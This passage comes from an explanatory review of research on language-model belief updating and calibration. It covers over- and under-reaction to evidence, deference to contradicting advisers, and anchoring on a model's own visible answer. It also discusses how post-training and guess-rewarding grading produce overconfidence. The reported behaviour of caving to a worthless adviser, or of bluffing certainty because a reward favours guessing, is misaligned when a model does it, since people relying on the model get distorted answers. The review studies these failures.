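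Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023) gave 500 people problems like this one, using signals of 16 different strengths (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*). They moved their estimates too far when the correct answer was below 60% and not far enough when it was above two-thirds. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were.

The researchers fitted a curve in which a signal of weight $w$ has an effect of $0.88\,w^{0.76}$. On this curve, people answer 52% when they should answer 51%, and 83% when they should answer 90%. They react correctly when the right answer is 64%, overreacting to weaker signals and underreacting to stronger ones. The proposed explanation is that people perceive the strength of a signal imprecisely and so pull their estimate of it towards a middling value.

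*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models repeated this pattern in the card-drawing tests from *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026). Other tests give different results.

### Models that move too little

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested base models from five families, with up to 15 billion parameters. One test prompt mentions a conversation about literature and continues "I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is". The researchers compared each model's token probabilities for "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" with and without the sentence about social observers. To calculate the correct change under Bayes' theorem, they also measured the probability each model assigned to that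 sentence when the text had already named one author or the other.

They made 6,460 such comparisons for each model and plotted the actual changes in log-odds against the changes implied by the model's own probabilities. A perfectly consistent model would have a slope of 1. The reported slopes ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, and larger models usually came closer to 1. Between 64% and 76% of the changes went in the right direction.

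The slope probably makes the models look worse than they are. The probability a model assigns to a sentence depends partly on accidents of wording, which add noise to the implied changes and lower the slope. If these are ordinary regression slopes, dividing each by the correlation between the actual and implied changes gives the ratio of their typical sizes. By that measure, the actual changes were 50% to 74% as large as the implied ones, which is still too small. Imran and colleagues suspect that their evidence sentences were part of the cause, because the slope was lower for sentences to which the models assigned lower probabilities.

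Models also underuse evidence when they must answer without reasoning first. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. The researchers judged players by their choices, so no one had to report a probability.

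After 15 rounds without extended reasoning, GPT-5 named a button that had, on average, a 52% chance of being the biased one, given what the model had seen. With extended reasoning, this rose to 80%, partly because the model chose more informative buttons to press. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the success lost to misusing evidence by 10.9 percentage points. The reasoning models then lost 2.9 points this way, compared with 5.8 for the 46 people who completed the game.

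Guiomar and colleagues modelled each player's final choice as a softmax over the four buttons' log-probabilities, each multiplied by a score scale fitted to the player's behaviour. In the weakest models this scale was close to zero, so their choices hardly depended on the evidence. The best models had a large scale, but this is not overconfidence, because the best strategy in this game is always to name the most probable button.

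### Too much weight on disagreement

Kumaran and colleagues found the opposite error when they gave Gemma 3 12B advice that contradicted its answer. After Gemma answered one of the questions about a city's latitude, they presented advice from an invented second language model and stated how often that model was right. In some versions, they replaced Gemma's first answer with "xx" to hide it from the model. They measured Gemma's confidence from its token probabilities at the calibrated temperature of 3.3.

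With the first answer hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times the Bayesian amount on average, and supporting advice by 1.1 times. Part of this difference may come from measuring the changes in probability, because confidence that is already high has little room to rise. Suppose a model is 80% confident and gives twice the proper weight to an adviser who is right 80% of the time. If the adviser agrees, the model's confidence rises to 98.5% instead of 94%, which is 1.3 times the correct change. If the adviser disagrees, it falls to 20% instead of 50%, which is twice the correct change.

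Gemma's switches between answers are clearer evidence. For each of three stated adviser accuracies, the researchers found the initial confidence at which Gemma switched to the adviser's answer half the time. At that level, the advice should exactly offset Gemma's initial preference for its own answer, so the log-odds of the initial confidence measure how much weight Gemma gave the advice.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Initial confidence at which Gemma switched half the time | Weight the advice received | Correct weight |
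|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 1.2 | 0 |
| 60% | 92% | 2.4 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 96% | 3.2 | 0.85 |

Although the researchers had told Gemma that 50% was chance, disagreement from an adviser no more accurate than that still cancelled out a confidence of 77%. The dog's opinion had a similar effect on answers to the exam questions described earlier.

### Holding on to a visible answer

After opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39% of the time when it was visible. With no advice, Gemma's confidence was 21 percentage points too high when its first answer was visible. The visible answer added no new information about the city, because Gemma had produced it from the same knowledge it used the second time.

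Gemma processed the question again rather than simply copying the answer it was shown. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by asking it which of two numbers was even and sometimes displaying the wrong number as its first answer. Gemma changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had put in a wrong one, compared with 8.8% when the answer was its own. The displayed answer acted more like supporting evidence, which clear knowledge could outweigh.

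A model can be both stubborn and easily swayed because a visible answer adds too much to the score of the option it names, and disagreement subtracts too much from that score. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, an opposing adviser left its confidence in that answer 30 points too low on average. When the answer was visible, the two errors partly cancelled, and its confidence ended 9 points too high. After the researchers subtracted the boost that the visible answer gave, disagreement still had about twice the effect it should have had. GPT-4o also showed both errors, but a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all.

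Earlier estimates also influence medical predictions. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked models for the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. When they kept the patient's current data fixed and raised only the previous risk estimate in the prompt from 10% to 90%, the new estimate from Qwen3-8B, their main model, rose by 26 points.

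It is unclear how large this effect should have been. The researchers chose the earlier figure, so it contained no real information about the patient. But if the model treated it as a summary of data it no longer had access to, a substantial effect would be reasonable. When Qwen3-8B was instead given its own previous estimate, its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. Including the previous estimate also increased the average error in the seven other models tested.

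### Telling weak evidence from strong

A model could react too strongly on average and still react more to strong evidence than to weak. Zeng and Zhang found this kind of graded response in the clinical study, where they altered the patients' breathing data by three different amounts and recorded the average change in the risk that Qwen3-8B stated.

| Change in the breathing data | Patient getting worse | Patient getting better |
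|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16 points | −12 points |
| Moderate | +31 points | −19 points |
| Strong | +45 points | −26 points |

Neutral information did not change the model's estimate. The model reacted more to bad news than to good. After the researchers adjusted for how far the previous estimate could rise or fall, this difference remained for moderate and strong changes but not for subtle ones. The study had no Bayesian answer to compare with, so a 16-point rise in response to a subtle change may be too large or too small.

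In poker, the correct probabilities can be calculated from the cards and the opponent's strategy. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain elicited 1,084 beliefs about hands from Llama 3.1 70B. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their size was almost uncorrelated with the size of the correct updates (about 0.06). It gave the worst category of hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Ilanyan and Jain conclude that the model changes its beliefs by nearly the same amount whatever the evidence, but random variation in its answers could produce similar numbers.

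The courtroom results lie between these two. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had six models act as the court in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. They compared the models' stated probability of guilt with a Bayesian estimate calculated from ratings of each piece of evidence. The two correlated moderately in large models and less in small ones. A correlation shows that the models ranked the cases sensibly, but they could still have moved their probabilities too far in every case.

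Cheng and colleagues also found more convictions when the evidence favouring the prosecution came first. Part of that difference is consistent with Bayes' rule. After the first of three rounds, GPT-5 convicted 87% of defendants in that order and 22% in the reverse order, but it had seen different evidence in each. The difference violates Bayes' rule only if it remains after the model has seen all the evidence.

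Models have more trouble judging how reliable a piece of evidence is. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on questions accompanied by passages of different quality. Conflicting explanations for school math problems raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's stated confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. On science questions, irrelevant passages lowered its confidence from 85% to 71%, which was appropriate because its accuracy also fell by 14 points.

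### Phrases that go with confidence

A model's own wording can also be weak evidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) examined the written reasoning of seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They added "So, the answer is" after the reasoning and measured confidence as the probability of the option the model chose, rescaled over the available options. They then looked for words and phrases that predicted this confidence.

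Surprisingly, "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence, while phrases about checking for mistakes were associated with lower confidence. This could happen without the phrases affecting confidence, for example if models check their work more on hard problems.

To test for an effect, the researchers told the models either to avoid or to use the five phrases most associated with high confidence. Avoiding them lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in six of the seven models. But using them also lowered it in five, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the phrases caused overconfidence. In Phi-4 mini, the instruction to use them cut accuracy from 66% to 24.5% and the ECE from 0.285 to 0.132. Its average confidence was therefore at most 38%, because average confidence and accuracy can't differ by more than the ECE. The instructions changed how the models reasoned,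 but the experiment doesn't show that the phrases themselves raise confidence.

### Whether the measurement or the reasoning explains the difference

Random errors in measuring a model's beliefs can make a rational model appear to overreact. Suppose the probability it actually assigns to a claim stays at 50%, while the measured values vary between 45% and 55%. The measured belief keeps moving even though the model has learned nothing, and high values tend to be followed by lower ones, as if the model were correcting an overreaction.

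Akke and colleagues corrected for this in a study of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that chose chemistry and biology experiments based on the results of earlier ones. Another language model read the five models' reasoning and estimated which ingredients or settings each model considered best. In a simulation, the uncorrected measures wrongly classified a rational agent as overreacting, and the corrected ones did not. All five models still overreacted after the correction, and estimates based on the experiments they chose gave the same result. The correction assumes that errors at different steps are independent, so it would not remove the bias if the estimating model consistently read too much certainty into the reasoning.

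The way researchers measure a model's belief affects the result, but it doesn't explain why some models move too far and others too little. Imran and colleagues used token probabilities, as did Kumaran and colleagues, and the two studies found errors in opposite directions. Kim and colleagues found that the method mattered when a passage reached the right answer by a guess or a vague memory. With such passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo's stated confidence on science questions went from 85% to 84%, while confidence measured by token probability or repeated sampling tended to rise.

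Reasoning doesn't reliably prevent overreaction either. It greatly improved the use of evidence in the button game, where a model can work out exact probabilities in writing from the rules. But models that reasoned before answering still overreacted in the experiment with the dog's advice and when choosing chemistry experiments. Overreaction appears most clearly when the evidence is somebody's disagreement or a new experimental result. It isn't a general property of language models, since the opposite error appears in base models and in models that answer at once.

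### What a large score scale predicts

A score scale that is too large by a fixed factor multiplies every change in log-odds by that factor, so it exaggerates weak and strong evidence alike. The table compares this prediction with two other patterns, each starting from 50%. The factor of 3.4 turns the correct answer to the urn problem into 80%.

| Correct answer | Scale 3.4 times too large | Curve fitted to people | Same reaction to any evidence |
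|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 53% | 52% | 80% |
| 60% | 80% | 61% | 80% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 83% | 80% |

In percentage points, a large scale distorts an answer more at 60% than at 90%, because the softmax responds most near a tie. A study that measures only percentage points could mistake this for a specific tendency to overreact to weak evidence. But a large scale cannot turn a correct answer of 90% into 83%. If models follow the human pattern, as in the card-drawing tests, a scale that is too large by a fixed amount cannot be the whole explanation. Such a scale also doesn't fit the poker results, in which the size of the reaction was almost unrelated to the evidence.

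Gemma's reaction to the worthless adviser is a more direct problem for claim 2. The advice should have had a weight of zero, and multiplying zero by any scale still gives zero, so something in the network must have treated disagreement itself as evidence. The claim might still explain the rest of the pattern. Between advisers with accuracies of 50% and 70%, the weight Gemma gave the advice rose by 2.0, when it should have risen by 0.85. Excess scale could produce that steeper rise, but the researchers had already divided the logits by 3.3, so the excess would have to be specific to advice.

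The small updates in base models are weaker evidence against claim 2 than they seem. Imran and colleagues calculated the correct update from each model's own probabilities. If a model's logits were too widely spread everywhere, both the actual update and the calculated one would grow, and the slope might stay about the same.

Instructions can also change the size of an update without any change to the weights or the softmax. After the first round of prosecution evidence, DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted 55.5% of defendants when Cheng and colleagues told it to follow Bayes' rule and 88% when they told it to give the evidence too much weight. Bini and colleagues found that asking models to make rational decisions reduced their biases. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that small transformers can learn to approximate exact Bayesian answers in controlled tasks, so the architecture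 does not force a model to overreact.

The urn problem would test claim 2 more directly than advice does, because it involves no disagreement and no doubt about the source. Researchers could vary the mix of balls from 51:49 to 99:1 and read the token probabilities of the two urns. If the logits are too large by a fixed factor, the change in log-odds should be that factor times the correct change for every mix, and dividing all the logits by that factor should correct every answer. If the change is instead too large for weak evidence and too small for strong evidence, that would point to an error in how the network computes the strength of the evidence, which no single temperature can correct.

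## Training as a rival explanation

A base model and the chat model built from it normally use the same softmax, yet the chat model tends to be much more overconfident. The shared softmax cannot by itself explain this difference, but training can, because some training methods reward calibrated probabilities and others reward certainty.

### The same softmax before and after post-training

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, measuring confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters. Turning a base model into a chat model usually changes both its weights and its input, because users wrap their questions in a chat template, a set of markers that label each part of the text as the user's or the assistant's. The researchers tested the post-trained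 weights with and without the template. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

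The average expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0.062 to 0.193 with the new weights and to 0.220 with the template, so the weights account for about five-sixths of the increase. Harder questions can't explain the worse calibration, because all six models also became more accurate. Gemma 3 4B ended with 58% accuracy and an ECE of 0.42, about the ECE it would have if it gave 100% confidence to every answer it chose.

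### Why cross-entropy rewards calibration

Suppose a model often meets a kind of question with two possible answers, A and B. A is right 60% of the time, and nothing in the questions shows when. If the model always gives A a probability of $p$, its average cross-entropy loss is

$$L(p) = -0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log (1-p)$$

The slope of this loss is zero when $0.6/p = 0.4/(1-p)$, which happens only at $p = 0.6$. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probability for A matches how often A is right.

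Reinforcement learning, which developers use in much of post-training, raises the probability of answers that earn more reward. If a question has two possible answers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%, the model might give the first with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p)$, or $0.4 + 0.2p$, which rises until $p$ reaches 1.

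| Probability of A | Average cross-entropy loss | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 99% | 1.85 | 0.60 |

A model with a softmax can produce any row of this table. Under cross-entropy, the second row is the best and the last row is by far the worst, but under the reward, the last row is the best. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which can keep $p$ below 1 but doesn't ensure that it stays at 0.6.

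Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of the argument for cross-entropy in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. A model is perfectly calibrated if and only if its loss can't be lowered by adjusting the probability of its favoured answer based on how confident it is. For example, a model that is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident can reduce its loss by lowering its confidence in those cases. The researchers assume, with only partial proof, that training on text makes such easy improvements.

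This is a problem for claim 2 in base models. If a base model's logits were too large by a fixed factor on ordinary text, dividing them by that factor would lower the loss, and training could do this just by shrinking the output layer's weights.

The argument seems to conflict with the earlier finding that cross-entropy can keep inflating the logits once a model has memorised its training examples. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the apparent conflict by differences in how developers train models. Language model developers watch the loss on text outside the training set and stop before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers usually care about the error rate and so often continue while the loss on new images gets worse. That would explain why some image classifiers are badly overconfident and base language models mostly are not.

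### Calibration over meanings

A model can answer a question with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of one token doesn't measure its confidence in the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped the ones with the same meaning. They defined confidence as the largest group's share of the responses and counted the model as right if that group's answer was right.

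The researchers tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families among others. The questions came from two sets of math problems (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each model saw five worked examples and answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning. This gave more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style.

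| | Word, phrase or sentence | Step-by-step reasoning on math |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained models | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated when they answered directly, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A model applies the softmax to generate each token of an answer, so if the softmax always sharpened probabilities too much, these base models should have been overconfident.

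The study also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was the base model. The second had learned to imitate sample answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning that also uses cross-entropy. The third had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

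Base models that reason are underconfident partly because of how the study measured confidence. Suppose half of a model's 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the rest end in many different mistakes. The right answer is the most common one, so the model counts as right, but its confidence is only 50%.

Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that reasoning would disrupt calibration. To make "Paris" a less likely answer, a model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, so it must be able to predict how often it will answer "Paris". On a hard math problem, it can't predict its answers this way until it has worked through the problem. To test this, they trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of a model's own final answers directly from the question. The models whose answers were easier to predict this way were better calibrated.

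### Results that complicate the contrast

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that base models are poorly calibrated on math benchmarks. Every base model it tested had an ECE above 0.3, mainly because of overconfidence, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers made the overconfidence worse. The theory doesn't guarantee calibration on problems that need reasoning, but Nakkiran and colleagues found underconfidence on them. The disagreement may come from how each study measured confidence. A model that makes a different mistake on each attempt has low agreement between samples, even if it assigns a probability near 1 to every token it writes.

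Token probability is especially misleading after a chain of reasoning. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the probability of the final answer token is biased if the reasoning has already named an answer. A model that has just written "therefore the answer should be C" will almost certainly write "C" next, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

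*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning produced much better calibration than GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, when both started from the same base models, although GRPO improved accuracy more. The base models already assigned a very high probability to the final answer token in nearly every sampled response. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model sometimes produces, so GRPO had almost no low-confidence answers to strengthen.

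Supervised fine-tuning also doesn't reliably preserve how well confidence ranks good outputs above bad ones. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure, and found that fine-tuning made this ranking worse in 112 and better in 104. But a model can rank its outputs well even if all its probabilities are too high, so these results don't measure overconfidence.

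### What post-training does to the logits

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed one model through its whole training by putting 22,267 factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B and to three stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented model built from it. The table gives the average gap between the two highest logits at the first token of the answer, and the shares of all questions that the model answered correctly and incorrectly with at least 95% confidence.

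| Stage | Gap between top two logits | Confident and right | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.26 | 6.5% | 0.28% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.47 | 13.3% | 1.16% |
| After DPO | 1.78 | 21.3% | 2.79% |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.02 | 24.6% | 3.83% |

The share of confident answers that were correct fell from 96% in the base model to 87% in the final one. This measure exaggerates the overconfidence because Huang and colleagues defined confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. A three-token answer with a probability of 0.95 for each token counts as 95% confident, although its overall probability is 0.86. The paper's tables also give different counts of confident errors for the same base model (63 in this comparison and 38 in another), so the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

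An increase in the score scale during post-training would explain the growing gap, but there are other possible causes. A base model may spread probability across several phrasings of the same answer, and learning a standard format would widen the gap at the first token without increasing the model's confidence in the facts.

In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues changed the gap between the top two logits by changing the training loss. They trained Mistral 7B with ordinary DPO, whose loss keeps falling however far the preferred response gets ahead of the rejected one, and with a version that caps this lead. After eight passes over the data, ordinary DPO had raised the average gap from 3.61 to 4.38 and the number of confident errors from 1,630 to 2,409. With the cap, the gap reached only 3.78, and there were 1,559 confident errors. Both versions used the same softmax, so the difference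 came from the training loss. After a single pass, though, the two versions differed by only 2%, so the cap matters mainly in unusually long training.

### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of grading models teaches them to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper give no credit for "I don't know".

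They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $c$, its expected score for answering is

$$c - (1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $c$ is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 75%, the paper's formula gives a penalty of 3 points, although the paper prints 2.

| Chance of being right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
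|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

The argument explains why a model guesses when it should abstain, but a model can guess without being overconfident. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. This suggests that the model spread its probability over many dates, as it should for a fact it didn't know, even though each reply looked certain to the reader.

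Grading can also produce overconfident probabilities if developers use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. As in the example with answers A and B, the model gets the most reward by always giving its best guess, so keeping any probability on "I don't know" gains it nothing. This may be why some post-trained models pick one of two wrong options where their base versions object. Kalai and colleagues argue from the incentives and did not train models under both scoring rules to compare them.

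### Probabilities that still separate right from wrong

After post-training, a model's probabilities can still help to show which of its answers are wrong. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) tested 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions. The highest softmax probability was consistently miscalibrated, but in models that did well on the questions it was lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Using a small set of labelled questions, they chose a probability threshold below which a model should abstain, and this improved performance.

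More accurate models separated right from wrong answers better, but they were not better calibrated. Excess scale would produce this pattern, because with two options it raises the confidence of every answer without changing how the answers rank by confidence. The result fits less well with a strong form of claim 1, because the probabilities keep much of the information about whether an answer is right.

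### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in the same answer when they appear to have given it themselves. They placed each option of an MMLU question in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked the model whether the answer was correct. The probability of "true" was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. When the model chose from phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high" confidence, the difference was 27 points on the researchers' scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with differences of 8 and 22 points.

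The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so the model hadn't chosen these answers itself. Because exactly one option is right, a consistent model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total averaged between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

The question, the answer, the weights and the softmax were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from how the network treats the label on the turn. The researchers suggest that the model is more confident in an answer in its own turn because it would normally have written only an answer it favoured. In the experiments with Gemma, the visible answer may have raised the model's confidence in the same way. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduces the overconfidence without retraining.

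### Hard questions, easy questions and underconfidence

Overconfidence also depends on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to state their confidence on several sets of questions. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were overconfident on hard logic problems from a law-school entrance exam, but all except the smallest model were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. This pattern also occurs in people, and psychologists call it the hard-easy effect.

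To vary only the difficulty, the researchers asked models to predict how long a person of a given sex and age would live, and to estimate the probability that the prediction was within a certain number of years of the truth. They calculated the correct probability from official US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' average estimate was 34%, while the correct probability was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, their average estimate was 81%, while the correct probability was 92%.

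The models' confidence therefore responded too little to difficulty. The correct probabilities for the two margins differ by 4.7 in log-odds, but the stated ones differ by only 2.1. A score scale that is too large would have the opposite effect, because it makes low probabilities lower and high ones higher. These are stated confidences, so they don't measure the softmax at the answer token, but they show that overconfidence on a hard test can come from confidence that varies too little with difficulty. Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to noise. If confidence only loosely follows the chance of being right, it will be too high on the hardest questions and too low on the easiest.

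Models can also be underconfident when they have good evidence. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes a forecast by an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In October 2025, the agent estimated the chance that more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. It found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many, which gives 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and gave a probability of only 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

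This example comes from a review of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The same review includes an overconfident forecast. The agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8% by the end of the year, but it fell by about 5%. Still, a general tendency towards certainty can't explain why the agent moved away from a conclusion it had already reached.

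### Neurons that control the score scale

If training sets the score scale, a network needs some way to adjust it, such as the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied. For example, if the hidden vector has a length of 10 and these neurons add a perpendicular component of 7.5 that the output layer almost ignores, the total length becomes 12.5. The final normalisation then shrinks the vector back to 10, which leaves the part that affects the logits 80% as long as before. With two candidates, a gap of 4 between their logits becomes 3.2, and the probability of the leading candidate drops from 98% to 96%.

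To find out when the model uses this control, the researchers took one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small and capped its activity at its average. The loss then fell slightly where the model had predicted the right token, but rose sharply in some places where it had been confidently wrong. In one text, the writer had misspelled "mesotherapy" as "mesotheraphy". After "Mes", GPT-2 predicted the usual spelling, and the neuron's activity reduced the loss from this mistake.

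They also gave the model 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat. During the repeat, limiting the same neuron reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been preventing a large increase in confidence. They then made three repetition-detecting attention heads attend only to the first token, and the neuron's activity fell almost to its level before the repeat. This shows that the neuron responds to a signal the model computes from the text.

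Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which can lower confidence by moving the output probabilities closer to how often each token occurs in general text. These neurons change the differences between particular tokens' logits, so a network can become less confident without shrinking all its logits.

Entropy neurons appeared in several model families, including Pythia, Gemma and Llama 2. Cross-entropy loss encourages a network to learn this kind of control over its confidence, because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. A reward that penalises confident mistakes no more than hesitant ones doesn't provide that incentive.

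### Could both explanations be right?

Someone who blames the softmax can reply that reinforcement learning rewards a wider gap between the logits, but the exponential lets a moderately wider gap produce near-certainty. With two candidates, raising the probability of one from 90% to 99.9% means widening the gap from 2.2 to 6.9, only about a threefold increase. If the odds depended instead on the square of the ratio between two positive scores, that ratio would have to rise from 3 to 32, about a tenfold increase.

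The reply is reasonable, but it gives the softmax a minor role. A language model needs to be able to assign probabilities near 100%, because some text is that predictable. Any output function that allows a probability of 99.9% also allows training to produce it where it isn't justified.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by training four copies of one base model. Two would keep the softmax and two would switch to a different output function, and all four would train on more text until they predicted it equally well. One copy in each pair would then be trained with cross-entropy and the other with a reward for right answers. If both reward-trained copies became equally overconfident, the softmax would be incidental. If only the softmax copy became overconfident, or if it became much more overconfident than the other at the same accuracy, the softmax would be part of the cause.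 The comparison between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO covers only half of this design, because all of its models used the softmax.

A less demanding test of how post-training changes confidence would be to restore the logits' original spread in a post-trained model, for example by setting the activity of its entropy neurons to their base-model values. If calibration recovered on many different tasks, post-training would mostly have changed the scale of the logits. If the model stayed overconfident, post-training would also have changed which answers the model favours, and adjusting the softmax's input scale would not correct that.

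## Ways to recover the strength of the evidence

If the softmax causes overconfidence, undoing its effects should make the model less overconfident. A suitable temperature corrects logits that are too widely spread (claim 2). Reading the raw logits, or replacing the softmax with another function, could recover the strength of the evidence that normalisation removes (claim 1), but only if the network computes that strength.

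### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest fix. A researcher runs a trained model on questions with known answers, records its logits, and finds the temperature that gives the lowest loss or expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher then divides the model's logits on new questions by that temperature.

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, and the logit of its chosen option is always 4 higher than each of the others. Its confidence is always 95%, but only 71 answers are right. A temperature of 2 halves this difference and lowers the confidence to 71%. The chosen options stay the same, so temperature scaling can't reduce accuracy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

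Dividing the logits by a single temperature often removes much of the calibration error. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators and found best temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0, which cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Kumaran and colleagues found a temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B, which is within the same temperature range.

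The logits were therefore too widely spread on these tasks, as expected if claim 2 is true. But *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that a temperature fitted to one dataset works poorly on others, which is evidence against the logits being too widely spread in general.

A high best temperature can also mean that a model's confidence contains little information. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applied temperature scaling to a model's written confidence in its answers to medical exam questions. The best temperature was 47.9, which turns a stated 60% into 50.2% and a stated 99% into 52.4%. This corrects the average confidence by removing almost all the differences in confidence between answers.

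Temperature scaling cannot distinguish a good option from the least bad one, because it uses only the gaps between logits. Suppose a model picks one option from each of 100 lists of four. In 80 of the lists, the logits are 9, 5, 5 and 5, and the top option is right 76 times. The other 20 contain no right answer, and their logits are −1, −5, −5 and −5. The model's confidence is 95% on every list, but its overall accuracy is 76%. A temperature of 1.78 lowers the confidence to 76% on every list, which brings the ECE to zero. However, the confidence is now 19 points too low on the first 80 lists and 76 points too high on the other 20.

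### Treating logits as evidence

In that example, the level of the logits would separate the two kinds of list perfectly. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed LogTokU, a method that uses this level. When they asked Llama 2 to name a president, it gave "Barack", the first token of its answer, a probability of only 0.377, because many other names would also have been correct. A low probability can therefore mean that a model has learned several good answers or that it has learned none.

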